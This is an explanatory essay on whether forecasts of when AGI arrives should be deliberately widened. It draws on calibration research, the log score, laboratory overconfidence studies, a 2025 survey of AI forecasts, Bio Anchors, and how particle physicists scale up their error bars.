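# Should AI forecasts be deliberately widened?

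## What does it mean to widen a forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at almost all cognitive work, though definitions vary. Researchers, companies and governments try to forecast when it will arrive, because the date affects what they should prepare for and how quickly. Careful forecasters give a range of dates instead of one year, and some also estimate the probability that AGI will end in catastrophe. Both kinds of estimate may suffer from people's common tendency to state ranges that are too narrow. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that ranges people are 90% sure of contain the truth as little as half the time.

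One remedy is for forecasters to work out the range that seems right and then deliberately publish a wider one. Supporters see this as an ordinary correction for a known error, like adding ten minutes to the estimate of a friend who always arrives late. Critics reply that a range can become too wide to be informative, and that a forecaster who has studied the question for years then sounds like someone who has never thought about it.

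A forecast can be wide without having been widened. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) wrote that he had "very wide error bars" on the future of language models and that his readers should too. He would not be surprised if the models outdid human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if after five years they had only become cheaper and somewhat better. His main reason is that he finds no evidence strong enough to exclude either future, and a forecaster who thinks that has a wide range from the start. But Carlini also notes that he wrongly took language models for toys between about 2018 and 2021. This second reason is much closer to the argument for widening, because it lowers confidence on the basis of past mistakes, whatever the current evidence looks like.

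### Reading a forecast aloud

A forecast of a date is a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100% among the coming years, giving more to the years that seem likelier. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord reports it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026).

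The curve peaks in 2028, which Kokotajlo considered the most likely single year. But he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then, because most of the probability was spread over a long tail of later years. His median, the date with half the probability before it and half after, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later.

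These numbers are easy to mix up. Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had compared an old peak year with a new median and reported the gap as a change of mind. Ord worries about single numbers in general, because most people who hear "4 years" take it to mean something like three to five. He imagines a policymaker who finally understands the whole curve and concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks this undersells the forecast but is still a much better summary than "4 years".

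The example is now out of date. By April 2026, AI Futures Project's medians for this milestone had moved earlier by about a year and a half (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35–65% chance of reaching it before 2028.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is one of two separate qualities that make a forecast good. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a weather forecasting method as calibrated if the events it assigns probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. For ranges, this means that 80% intervals should contain the truth in about 80% of cases. Overprecision is a failure of calibration in which the intervals contain the truth less often than the forecaster claims. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy)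 distinguishes it from overrating one's own performance and overrating one's rank among other people, which are also called overconfidence. A forecaster can be modest about her abilities and still give ranges that are too narrow.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. One forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. Over the year she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. A second forecaster studies the incoming fronts and announces 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. He is just as well calibrated, but his forecasts are far more useful because they are sharper, meaning more concentrated.

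Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, made the same point for ranges with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew an outcome scattered around it. An "ideal" forecaster saw the state and centred her range on it. A "climatological" forecaster did not see it and gave the same long-run range every time. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome in 90.0% of rounds, and the climatological forecaster's in 90.7%. The two were about equally well calibrated, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide and the climatological forecaster's were 4.65.

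The log score does distinguish the two forecasters. It grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The three statisticians use it as a penalty, so lower is better, and the ideal forecaster averaged 1.41 against the other's 1.75.

Suppose the ideal forecaster worries about overconfidence and widens her intervals to the climatological width of 4.65, still centring each one on the state she sees. Her "90%" intervals would then contain the outcome about 98% of the time. She would lose both sharpness and calibration. The climatological forecaster's intervals are calibrated at that width only because he lacks her information.

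Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. This rule supports widening up to a point. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, they are too narrow and she ought to widen them. Once they contain the truth as often as she says they do, widening them further makes her forecasts less sharp without improving their calibration.

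Applying this to AGI is harder than applying it to rain. Calibration is measured over many forecasts and outcomes, but AGI will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can count how many of Kokotajlo's 80% intervals for AGI turned out to contain the date. Anyone who thinks such intervals are too narrow has to argue from other forecasts, by the same people or about similar questions. Readers can see how much sharpness a wider forecast loses as soon as it is published, but they have to infer any improvement in calibration.

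### A forecast to work with

Real forecasts have irregular shapes, so this example uses an invented one that can be worked out by hand. A forecaster's median for AGI is 4 years from now, and her 90% interval runs from 16 months to 12 years. Her distribution is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The two ends of her interval are therefore the same factor away from the median, rather than the same number of years. Here the factor is 3, since 4 years divided by 3 is 16 months and 4 years multiplied by 3 is 12 years.

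The shape suits waiting times, which cannot fall below zero but can run on for a long time. It also reproduces the lopsidedness of Kokotajlo's curve. The peak comes early, at about 2.6 years, and the average waiting time, which the long tail pulls upward, is 5 years. (A lognormal also assumes that AGI arrives eventually. A forecaster who doubts that has to set some probability aside for "never".)

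Her forecast is much narrower than Kokotajlo's was. Both have a median about four years out, but her 80% interval ends a little after nine years, while his ended more than 24 years out. If her record shows that she is usually too sure of herself, how should she change these numbers?

### Three ways to widen

A forecaster who deliberately widens her range is usually adjusting a first estimate to reach her final view, not publishing a wider range than she believes. If she learns that her ranges usually come out too narrow, she has reason to think her current range is too narrow too, and she should now believe the wider one. The AI Futures Project separates the first estimate from the final view. It publishes the output of a quantitative model and then, for each author, an "all-things-considered" forecast, which adjusts that output for whatever the author thinks the model leaves out.

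The most direct method is to stretch the whole distribution, keeping the median fixed and moving everything else away from it. In the invented forecast, doubling the spread on the logarithmic scale turns the factor of 3 into a factor of 9, so the 90% interval now runs from about 5 months to 36 years. (The doubling is only for illustration; the right size for the correction depends on track records.) A forecaster who does this is saying that AGI might take decades longer than she thought, and also that it might come within months.

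In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), Kokotajlo kept the model's median but added uncertainty in both directions. This gave him a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. The reasons he gave were specific to the problem: he did not trust the model very much, it clashed with his intuitions, and it relied heavily on a single trend in how long a coding task AI can complete. He did not cite a measured record of overprecision.

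A second method is to mix in a broad distribution. The forecaster gives her original forecast only part of the weight and gives the rest to a much vaguer one. Suppose the invented forecast keeps 80% of the weight, and the other 20% goes to a lognormal with a median of 20 years and a 90% interval from 2 to 200 years. The early end of the combined interval hardly changes from 16 months, while the median rises from 4 years to about 4.6 and the late end rises from 12 years to just over 50. Nearly all of the added uncertainty is in the distant future, but only because this vague forecast has such a late median. One with an earlier median would widen the interval differently.

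Ord also suggests a mixture, but of experts' forecasts. In his essay for Forethought, he compares the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 for AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and says a reader "could do a lot worse" than to combine the three. The arithmetic is the same, but the extra width here comes from disagreement between informed people rather than from a general suspicion of human confidence.

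Actual adjustments are often less tidy than either method. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, used the same model with his own settings to forecast when AI will be able to take over all of a leading project's coding. He then moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, citing unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. This adjustment both widened the forecast and changed his central estimate. A reader who sees only the final numbers cannot tell how much of the change is due to each.

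The third method is to shrink a probability toward some reference value. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, did this to two points on a date forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which he wrote with Lifland and Kokotajlo. The model gave a 70% chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030, and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this "too confident" and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Both cuts move the probability closer to 50% but also closer to zero, so we can't tell from the figures alone which reference value he had in mind, if any. In the same post, Kokotajlo made his own forecast slightly more confident than the model's because three different ways of estimating the date had given him similar answers.

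A forecaster can widen a date forecast by stretching or mixing instead of shrinking, but shrinking is the only way to widen a probability of catastrophe. A catastrophe either happens or does not, so a 10% chance of one implies a 90% chance of none, and those two numbers are the entire distribution. The forecaster has no other outcomes to spread the probability over and no interval to stretch around a fixed middle. To make the forecast less concentrated, she has to change the 10% itself.

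Forecasters sometimes give a range for a probability, such as "between 5% and 20%". The range describes how far the forecaster's number might move if she thought longer or learned more. It can widen without changing her current probability. If she is evenly torn between 5% and 20%, her probability for the event is the average, 12.5%. If she becomes less sure and is evenly torn between 1% and 24%, it is still 12.5%.

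So she has to move the number, and she needs to decide what to move it toward. If she moves it a quarter of the way from 10% to 50%, she gets 20%, but if she moves it a quarter of the way to 2%, she gets 8%. Both changes reflect less confidence in the original estimate, but the first gives a chance of catastrophe 2.5 times as high as the second.

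## Are forecasts about AI too narrow?

Most of the evidence that people's ranges are too narrow comes from laboratory experiments on general knowledge. Researchers ask volunteers to give ranges, at a stated level of confidence, for numbers they are unlikely to know exactly, and then count how many ranges contain the right answer.

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa, 1982), which had been circulating since 1969, describes an early experiment of this kind. Subjects estimated ten quantities, among them US egg production in 1965. For each one, they gave a low value that they thought had a 25% chance of being too high, and a high value that they thought had a 25% chance of being too low. Half of the right answers should have fallen between the two values, but only about a third did. Alpert and Raiffa then told some subjects how badly people usually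 do at this, and added: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (A fractile is a point on a distribution, such as the value with 25% of the probability below it.) *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) reports that this raised the share of ranges that contained the right answer from 33% to 43%, still short of 50%.

Even so, Alpert and Raiffa wrote that telling people to spread out their ranges was "not good enough", because results varied so much between questions and between people (quoted in the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges*, 2025). A correction that is right on average will leave some ranges too narrow and make others too wide.

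Block and Harper's first experiment shows how much the accuracy of people's ranges can depend on the question. They asked 100 psychology students for 50% ranges. Half estimated familiar quantities, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, and half estimated unfamiliar ones, such as the area of Singapore. The ranges contained the truth 49% of the time for familiar quantities, which is almost perfect, but only 29% of the time for unfamiliar ones. Students gave wider ranges when they knew less, but not wide enough to make up for their ignorance. A written warning against overconfidence raised the 29% to 38%. Nobody has seen AGI arrive before, so its date seems more like an unfamiliar quantity than a familiar one.

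The size of the effect also depends on how researchers ask. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite an experiment in which people's 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave a single range, but 57% of the time when they gave the low and high values separately, although the two requests should be equivalent. In later experiments, Block and Harper found that people were less overconfident if they first had to write down a single best guess. This was surprising because a popular theory held that people start from a best guess and adjust too little.

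Changing the task can reverse the error. Block and Harper discuss an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people's 80% ranges contained the truth only 52% of the time. A second group judged the odds that values produced by the first group were above the truth. Their answers were too cautious. Events they gave a 34% chance happened 26% of the time.

AI forecasters often build a model or draw a whole curve and then read a range off it, rather than naming a range on the spot. Their errors may therefore be smaller than those in the worst laboratory results, although 57% is still far below 80%.

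### Too narrow, or in the wrong place?

A range can miss because it is too narrow or because its centre is wrong, and we can't tell which from the share of hits alone. The forecaster whose median for AGI is 4 years has a 90% interval of 16 months to 12 years, a factor of 3 on either side. Suppose she used the same factor for many earlier AI milestones, and only half of those ranges contained the truth.

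If half of her misses came too early and half too late, her medians are fine but her ranges are too narrow, so widening them is the right correction.

But suppose her spread is right and milestones typically arrive in a third of the time she expects. Half of them will come before the early end of her range and almost none after the late end, so her ranges will again be right half the time. She could restore a 90% hit rate by stretching each range to a factor of about 7. Her AGI forecast would then run from 7 months to 28 years, with the median still at 4 years. Or she could divide all her dates by three, which gives a median of 16 months and a range from about 5 months to 4 years. Both ranges would contain the truth 90% of the time, but the second is far narrower, and people who relied on it would plan with much more urgency.

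Widening a forecast provides some protection if it is centered in the wrong place, but it sacrifices more precision than necessary if the forecaster could have found out which way she was wrong and shifted the forecast instead.

### Do experts give better ranges?

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This made it hard to mistake general differences between the groups, such as age, for an effect of expertise. Everyone gave a 90% interval for each question, after being reminded that about four of the 40 intervals should miss the correct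 answer.

On questions whose answer was a percentage, such as the share of UCSD students who were graduate students, the experts' intervals contained the right answer 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference too small to be reliable. The experts did know more, since the middles of their intervals were closer to the right answers. That should have given them many more hits, but their intervals were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

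Experts did somewhat better when the answer was a quantity, such as IBM's revenue. Their intervals contained the correct answer 43% of the time, against 36% for novices, because they were centred closer to it and were no narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was an exception, caused by students struggling with industry figures in the billions.

The experts in this experiment knew the subject but did not estimate such numbers for a living. Practice does not reliably prevent people from giving intervals that are too narrow, though. McKenzie and colleagues describe earlier research on exchange-rate forecasts, in which both experts' and amateurs' 90% intervals contained the true value between 40% and 56% of the time. Professional auditors did much better at estimating account balances. Their 98% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were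 if anything too wide. But the experimenters had given them detailed training in probability, so their expertise may not explain their better results. Weather forecasters, who find out every day whether it rained, can also become very well calibrated.

Other people expect experts to do better than this. In a second experiment, 136 students guessed how often the intervals for the percentage questions had been right. They guessed about 48% for novices, which was nearly right, and about 75% for experts, which was far too high. People are a little more realistic about their own intervals. McKenzie and colleagues note that in several studies, including Soll and Klayman (2004), people who estimated how many of their own intervals contained the truth typically gave a figure below their stated confidence but above the actual rate.

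McKenzie and colleagues suggest that feedback helps explain this. Experts can see immediately how wide a range is, but not how well calibrated it is, so they have more opportunity to learn to give informative ranges than well-calibrated ones. People who forecast AGI do not yet have an outcome to check their forecasts against.

### Forecasts of the near future

Forecasts about smaller steps in AI can be scored within a year or two. Carlini invited readers to make such forecasts in *You should forecast the future of AI* (November 2024). He complained that many people held very confident opinions about AI's future and would have been just as confident five years earlier.

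In Carlini's 2025 analysis of readers' 90% ranges, readers disagreed so much on one question about programming that no possible answer lay inside more than half of their ranges. At least half of the ranges therefore had to be wrong, whatever happened. If calibrated forecasters miss 10% of the time on average, at least half of them can miss on no more than one question in five. This test can be applied before the outcome is known, so it also works for forecasts about AGI. It doesn't show whose ranges are wrong, or whether those people should have chosen wider ranges or different centres.

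An older survey of experts seems to suggest that forecasts are not too narrow. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would be able to do various tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts whose dates had since passed and reported that the experts' 90% intervals had failed only once. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would by then have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not. The writer would have been "in awe" of the panel if not for the results of a later survey. Even without that later survey, one miss would be weak evidence of skill, since very wide intervals would also rarely miss.

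The best recent test is a survey by the organisation AI Digest on what would happen in AI during 2025. It drew 421 people, mainly through social media and a newsletter. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast, and 111 to 149 of them gave a usable one on each question.

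| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |
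| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

Taken together, 702 of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, or about 77%. The respondents had claimed 80%, so they were only slightly too confident. That is a far better result than the 39% and 57% from the laboratory. On three of the benchmarks their ranges were, if anything, too wide. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the figure of 85.8% may refer to the earlier score.)

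I would not put much weight on the exact 77%. The 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes, and a single surprise affects everyone's answer to a question. If revenue had grown more slowly, the total might have been above 80%. Most respondents gave no interval, and those who did may have been unusually careful. They were also forecasting only about a year ahead, on questions that supplied a recent value as a starting point. AGI forecasters have no such starting point, and many are looking much further ahead.

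The three lowest hit rates belong to the three questions on which the median forecast was furthest off, which suggests the ranges were misplaced more than they were too narrow. For example, the survey's revenue question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome, because revenue grew almost fivefold. Wider ranges would have included the outcome more often, but a newer starting figure would have reduced the error without widening the ranges.

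On Cybench, some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Others did not extrapolate the existing trend. Such mistakes push many forecasts in the same direction, so averaging the forecasts does not remove the error.

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% too high. Nearly a quarter of individual intervals still missed the result, so an accurate group median is little evidence that each member's range is wide enough.

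The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. None of these forecasts was extreme, and three events are too few to show whether such probabilities should be closer to 50% or further from it.

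### Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast

One-year forecasts cannot show how well people forecast over decades. The nearest thing to a test is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually known as Bio Anchors, which centred its forecast for AGI on the 2050s. Cotra later came third in the AI Digest survey. Her 2020 forecast can't be scored yet, but most forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander examined what had gone wrong.

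Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons with biology such as the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated how quickly developers would get there, which depends partly on how much hardware they can afford and partly on algorithmic progress (better methods that achieve the same result with less computation). Alexander thinks most of this has held up well, including her forecasts of spending and of the price of computation. But she estimated that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate is 200%.

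Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective computation, or a factor of a trillion. By a rough calculation, covering that distance takes about 22 years with Cotra's assumptions, under which effective computation grows about 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years at the more recent estimate of 10.7-fold. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress raises growth to roughly 8-fold a year and shortens the wait to about 13 years, so that rate accounts for most of the difference. A fuller recalculation, using Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, moved its median from 2043 to 2030.

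Cotra had warned readers about this number. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was an image recognition paper that measured how much less computation developers needed to match a 2012 system. She adjusted the paper's estimate toward slower progress because she thought that improvements on a narrow, well-defined problem might overstate improvements in general. Later research showed that the measured pace can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that progress is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found.

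Her forecast was too late and too confident. The model gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date that is now the median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised it for treating algorithmic efficiency and other central quantities as single values instead of distributions. Alexander thinks that using distributions might have shown how much the result depended on algorithmic progress, and given an early date more probability.

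Adding uncertainty about algorithmic progress at the right point in the Bio Anchors model would have been more useful than widening its final forecast, because it would have shown readers which number to investigate. If a lognormal forecast gives a 10% chance to dates before some year, doubling its spread raises that chance to about 26%. Widening the Bio Anchors forecast would have led readers to take early AGI more seriously, but the median would still have been in the 2050s.

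A commenter at Astral Codex Ten suggested that perhaps social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less, because she had almost no other research on algorithmic progress to choose from. The commenter answered that Cotra's later update shortened her forecast through about five other changes, so she had other ways to adjust the model. The dispute is hard to settle, but it matters for widening. If forecasters lean toward dates that sound reasonable, their errors will tend to fall on one side, and stretching a range equally in both directions corrects such errors poorly.

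### Published ranges are often wide already

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a broad probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive, mainly because well-informed people continue to disagree. A forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that equally capable colleagues are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than she does, even though this should happen about half the time between equals. These colleagues also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

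Disagreement among experts is a good reason for humility, but it does not show that each expert's range is too narrow, because the ranges may overlap enough for all of them to be right. Ord himself points out that the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil overlap a good deal despite very different medians, so they would not obviously fail the test that Carlini's readers failed. A forecaster who takes disagreement seriously should also usually do more than widen her range. If her median is 4 years and most of her peers say 15, she has reason to move her median later as well.

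Ord's second reason is that many experts already have broad distributions. Even Kokotajlo, whom people often treat as a champion of short timelines, had an 80% interval that ran past 2050. Every leading forecast that Epoch AI collected in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Ord's own interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038.

These examples suggest that many forecasters already give wide distributions, and that the trouble starts when somebody reduces one to a single year. Ord describes this happening to *AI 2027*. The scenario was meant to illustrate one important possibility, but many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. By the time Kokotajlo was helping to write it, he no longer thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2027. Printing his 80% interval might have changed the headlines, but widening his distribution would not have.

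Some forecasts are narrow even when reported in full. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030", a range of about five years. Surveys, by contrast, can make individual forecasts look wider than they are. When Grace and her colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the combined forecasts had 80% intervals running from years to centuries. But individual answers varied wildly, and combining them produces a wide curve even if each researcher is quite sure of a different date.

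Even a range of several decades may be too narrow. Bio Anchors allowed for many possible dates, but most of them were later than the dates forecasters now take most seriously.

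## How much wider should a forecast be?

A forecaster with a record of past ranges can calculate how far to widen the next one. Suppose only half of her 90% intervals have contained the truth, as in the worse laboratory results, and outcomes are normally distributed around her best guesses. In that distribution, 50% of outcomes lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the centre, and 90% lie within 1.645. Her intervals have extended 0.674 standard deviations each way instead of 1.645, so she should multiply their width by 1.645/0.674, or about 2.44.

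By the same calculation, the factor would be about 1.6 if 70% of her 90% intervals had contained the truth, and 3.1 if only 40% had. The 80% intervals in AI Digest's survey contained the outcome 77% of the time, so they needed to be only about 6% wider.

The invented AGI forecast has a median of 4 years and a 90% interval from 16 months to 12 years, a factor of 3 on either side. To make the interval 2.44 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, we raise 3 to the power 2.44, which gives a factor of about 14.6. The new interval runs from about 3 months to 58 years.

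The forecaster could also stretch the forecast in plain years. The late end is 8 years after the median, and multiplying that gap by 2.44 gives 19.5 years, which puts the late end about 24 years from now. The early end moves from 2.7 years before the median to 6.5 years before it, which is two and a half years ago. AGI has not arrived, so she would have to cut off the part of the curve that lies in the past and move that probability elsewhere.

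The choice of scale alone moves the late end by more than 30 years, and a hit rate can't show which scale is right, so she has to look at the sizes of her past errors. She should stretch in plain years if she is typically wrong by about two years, whether she expected a milestone in two years or in twenty, and on the logarithmic scale if she is typically wrong by a factor of two. We'd expect the second kind of error from someone who misjudges the speed of progress. A forecaster who thinks AI is improving half as fast as it is will expect a two-year wait to last four years and a ten-year wait to last twenty. Most of the error in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast came from a rate of progress, so the logarithmic scale seems the better default for AGI.

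Even on the right scale, the factor of 2.44 is imprecise. If the forecaster has only 20 past intervals, and 10 were right, her long-run hit rate could plausibly be anything from 27% to 73%. The factor could then be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.7, which would put the late end of her AGI forecast between 21 and more than 700 years away.

The bell curve is also an assumption. A commenter on *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* points out that errors in scientific measurements often have much heavier tails, sometimes close to those of a Cauchy distribution, in which enormous errors are fairly common. With Cauchy errors, the factor needed to raise a 50% hit rate to 90% is 6.3, so the forecaster's interval would end more than 4,000 years from now.

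### Is it better to be too wide or too narrow?

Since nobody will know the right factor exactly, it matters which mistake costs more. The log score gives a clear answer. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution and a forecaster has the right centre, but her stated spread is *k* times the true one. Compared with a forecaster who has the spread right, her expected loss is

ln *k* + 1/(2*k*²) − 1/2.

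The term ln *k* is the penalty for spreading the probability more thinly. The term 1/(2*k*²) comes from the squared distance between the outcome and the centre, measured in the forecaster's own standard deviations. When her spread is right, *k* is 1 and the second term equals 1/2, so subtracting 1/2 makes the loss zero.

A spread twice the right size lowers the expected log score by 0.32, while a spread half the right size lowers it by 0.81. On a geometric average, a forecaster whose spread is twice the right size gives the actual outcome about 73% as much probability as she would with the right spread, compared with about 45% if her spread is half the right size.

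This is because probability falls very quickly in the tails of a normal curve. Doubling the spread halves the probability near the centre, and no outcome loses more than half. But if a forecaster halves the spread, an outcome two standard deviations from the centre appears to be four away, and she gives it about 1/200 of the probability it should have. She loses more from a few such surprises than she gains from being sharper the rest of the time.

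Suppose the AGI forecaster is unsure whether she needs the factor of 2.44 or no correction at all. She loses 0.48 if she widens unnecessarily and 1.58 if she fails to widen when she should have. If she has to choose between the two, she should widen if she thinks there is more than about a 23% chance that the correction is needed.

She can do better by choosing a spread in between. If she has to publish a normal curve on the logarithmic scale, the best spread is the root mean square of the spreads she considers possible. To calculate it, she squares each spread, averages the squares weighted by probability, and takes the square root. With even odds on 1 and 2.44, this gives 1.86, and her interval runs from about 6 months to 31 years. The ordinary average would have been 1.72, so the asymmetry justifies only a slightly wider spread.

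The argument becomes less convincing when the forecaster worries about very large errors. Suppose she is 90% sure that her spread is right but gives a 10% chance to its being ten times too small. The squares make the unlikely case dominate, and the rule tells her to widen 3.3 times, so that her interval ends 150 years from now. (She would score better by mixing the two curves, since uncertainty about the spread fattens the tails.)

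The log score also penalizes absurdly wide forecasts very lightly. If the forecaster needed to widen her interval by a factor of 2.44 but left it alone, she would lose 1.58. To lose as much by being too wide, she would have to make the spread eight times larger than the corrected one, and her interval would end about seven billion years from now. No one planning for AGI would consider those two mistakes equally bad.

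Other scores can reverse the result. The continuous ranked probability score, another common way to grade whole distributions, measures errors in the units of the quantity being forecast. For a normal forecast with the right centre, it penalises a spread double the right size twice as heavily as a spread half the right size. So the case for erring wide depends on how much it matters to avoid giving almost no probability to something that then happens. It matters a great deal to someone who would not prepare at all for AGI within two years if a forecast gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance.

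### Fields that widen by rule

Particle physicists widen their error bars when experiments disagree. PDG's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), the Particle Data Group's compilation of quantities such as particle masses and lifetimes, averages the published measurements and then checks whether they are further apart than their stated errors would suggest. It adds up the squared distances from the average, each in units of that experiment's error, to get a total called χ². With *N* measurements and accurate errors, the total should be about *N* − 1. If it is moderately larger, the group multiplies the error of the average by a scale factor:

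*S* = √(χ²/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose one laboratory measures 10 ± 1 and another 16 ± 1. The average is 13, and if both stated errors were right, the error on the average would be 0.7. But χ² is 18, so *S* is about 4.2, and the group would report 13 ± 3, which covers the range from one measurement to the other. The PDG explains that at least one laboratory has probably underestimated its error, and since it doesn't know which, it assumes they all did by the same factor. It doesn't change the central value, and readers who disagree can divide the error by *S* to recover the original. When the measurements are very far apart, the group may not use the average.

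This method doesn't require knowing the true answer, so AGI forecasters could try it now. Suppose the invented forecaster, whose median is 4 years, is compared with a peer whose median is 15 years and whose 90% interval also extends by a factor of 3 on either side. On the logarithmic scale, *S* is 1.4. Multiplying the width of her interval by 1.4 on that scale would give 10 months to 19 years. But two forecasts are a very small sample, and the method works best when errors are independent. AI forecasters read each other's work and rely on much of the same data, so they could all agree and still be wrong.

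The Harvard physicist Alexander Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, measured actual errors by comparing old measurements with much more precise recent ones, using 340 pairs from particle and nuclear physics. He counted how many of the old standard errors separated each pair. The 1961 value for the mass of the electron, for instance, was 3.3 standard errors from the 1990 value. If the old standard errors had been right and the actual errors normally distributed, about 5% of the measurements would have been more than two standard errors off, but 15 to 30% were. About 5% were more than four standard errors off, which is about 700 times the share that a normal distribution predicts.

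Shlyakhter then did the same for United Nations population projections and US government energy projections. These came with low and high estimates but no stated probability, so he assumed that the forecasters were 68% sure the true value would fall between them. (If they were surer, they were even more overconfident than he calculated.) Their errors were much worse than the physicists'.

He summarised each record with a number *u*. When *u* is 0, the stated errors are right. When it is 1, the true standard deviation is on average about 1.8 times the stated one, and when it is 3, about 3.4 times. He found *u* to be about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for population and energy. For large errors, he approximates the chance of missing by more than *x* stated standard deviations as e^(−*x*/(0.7*u* + 0.6)). A 95% interval, which normally extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, has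 to extend 3.8 for physical measurements and about 8 for population and energy.

Even these factors leave out some of the worst errors. *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994), a longer account, reports that about a quarter of the energy projections missed by more than 100 of his standard deviations. Shlyakhter dropped them because he thought errors that large must have a cause other than uncertainty about the model's inputs. A forecaster who uses his factor therefore protects herself against ordinary overconfidence, but not against a model that is altogether wrong.

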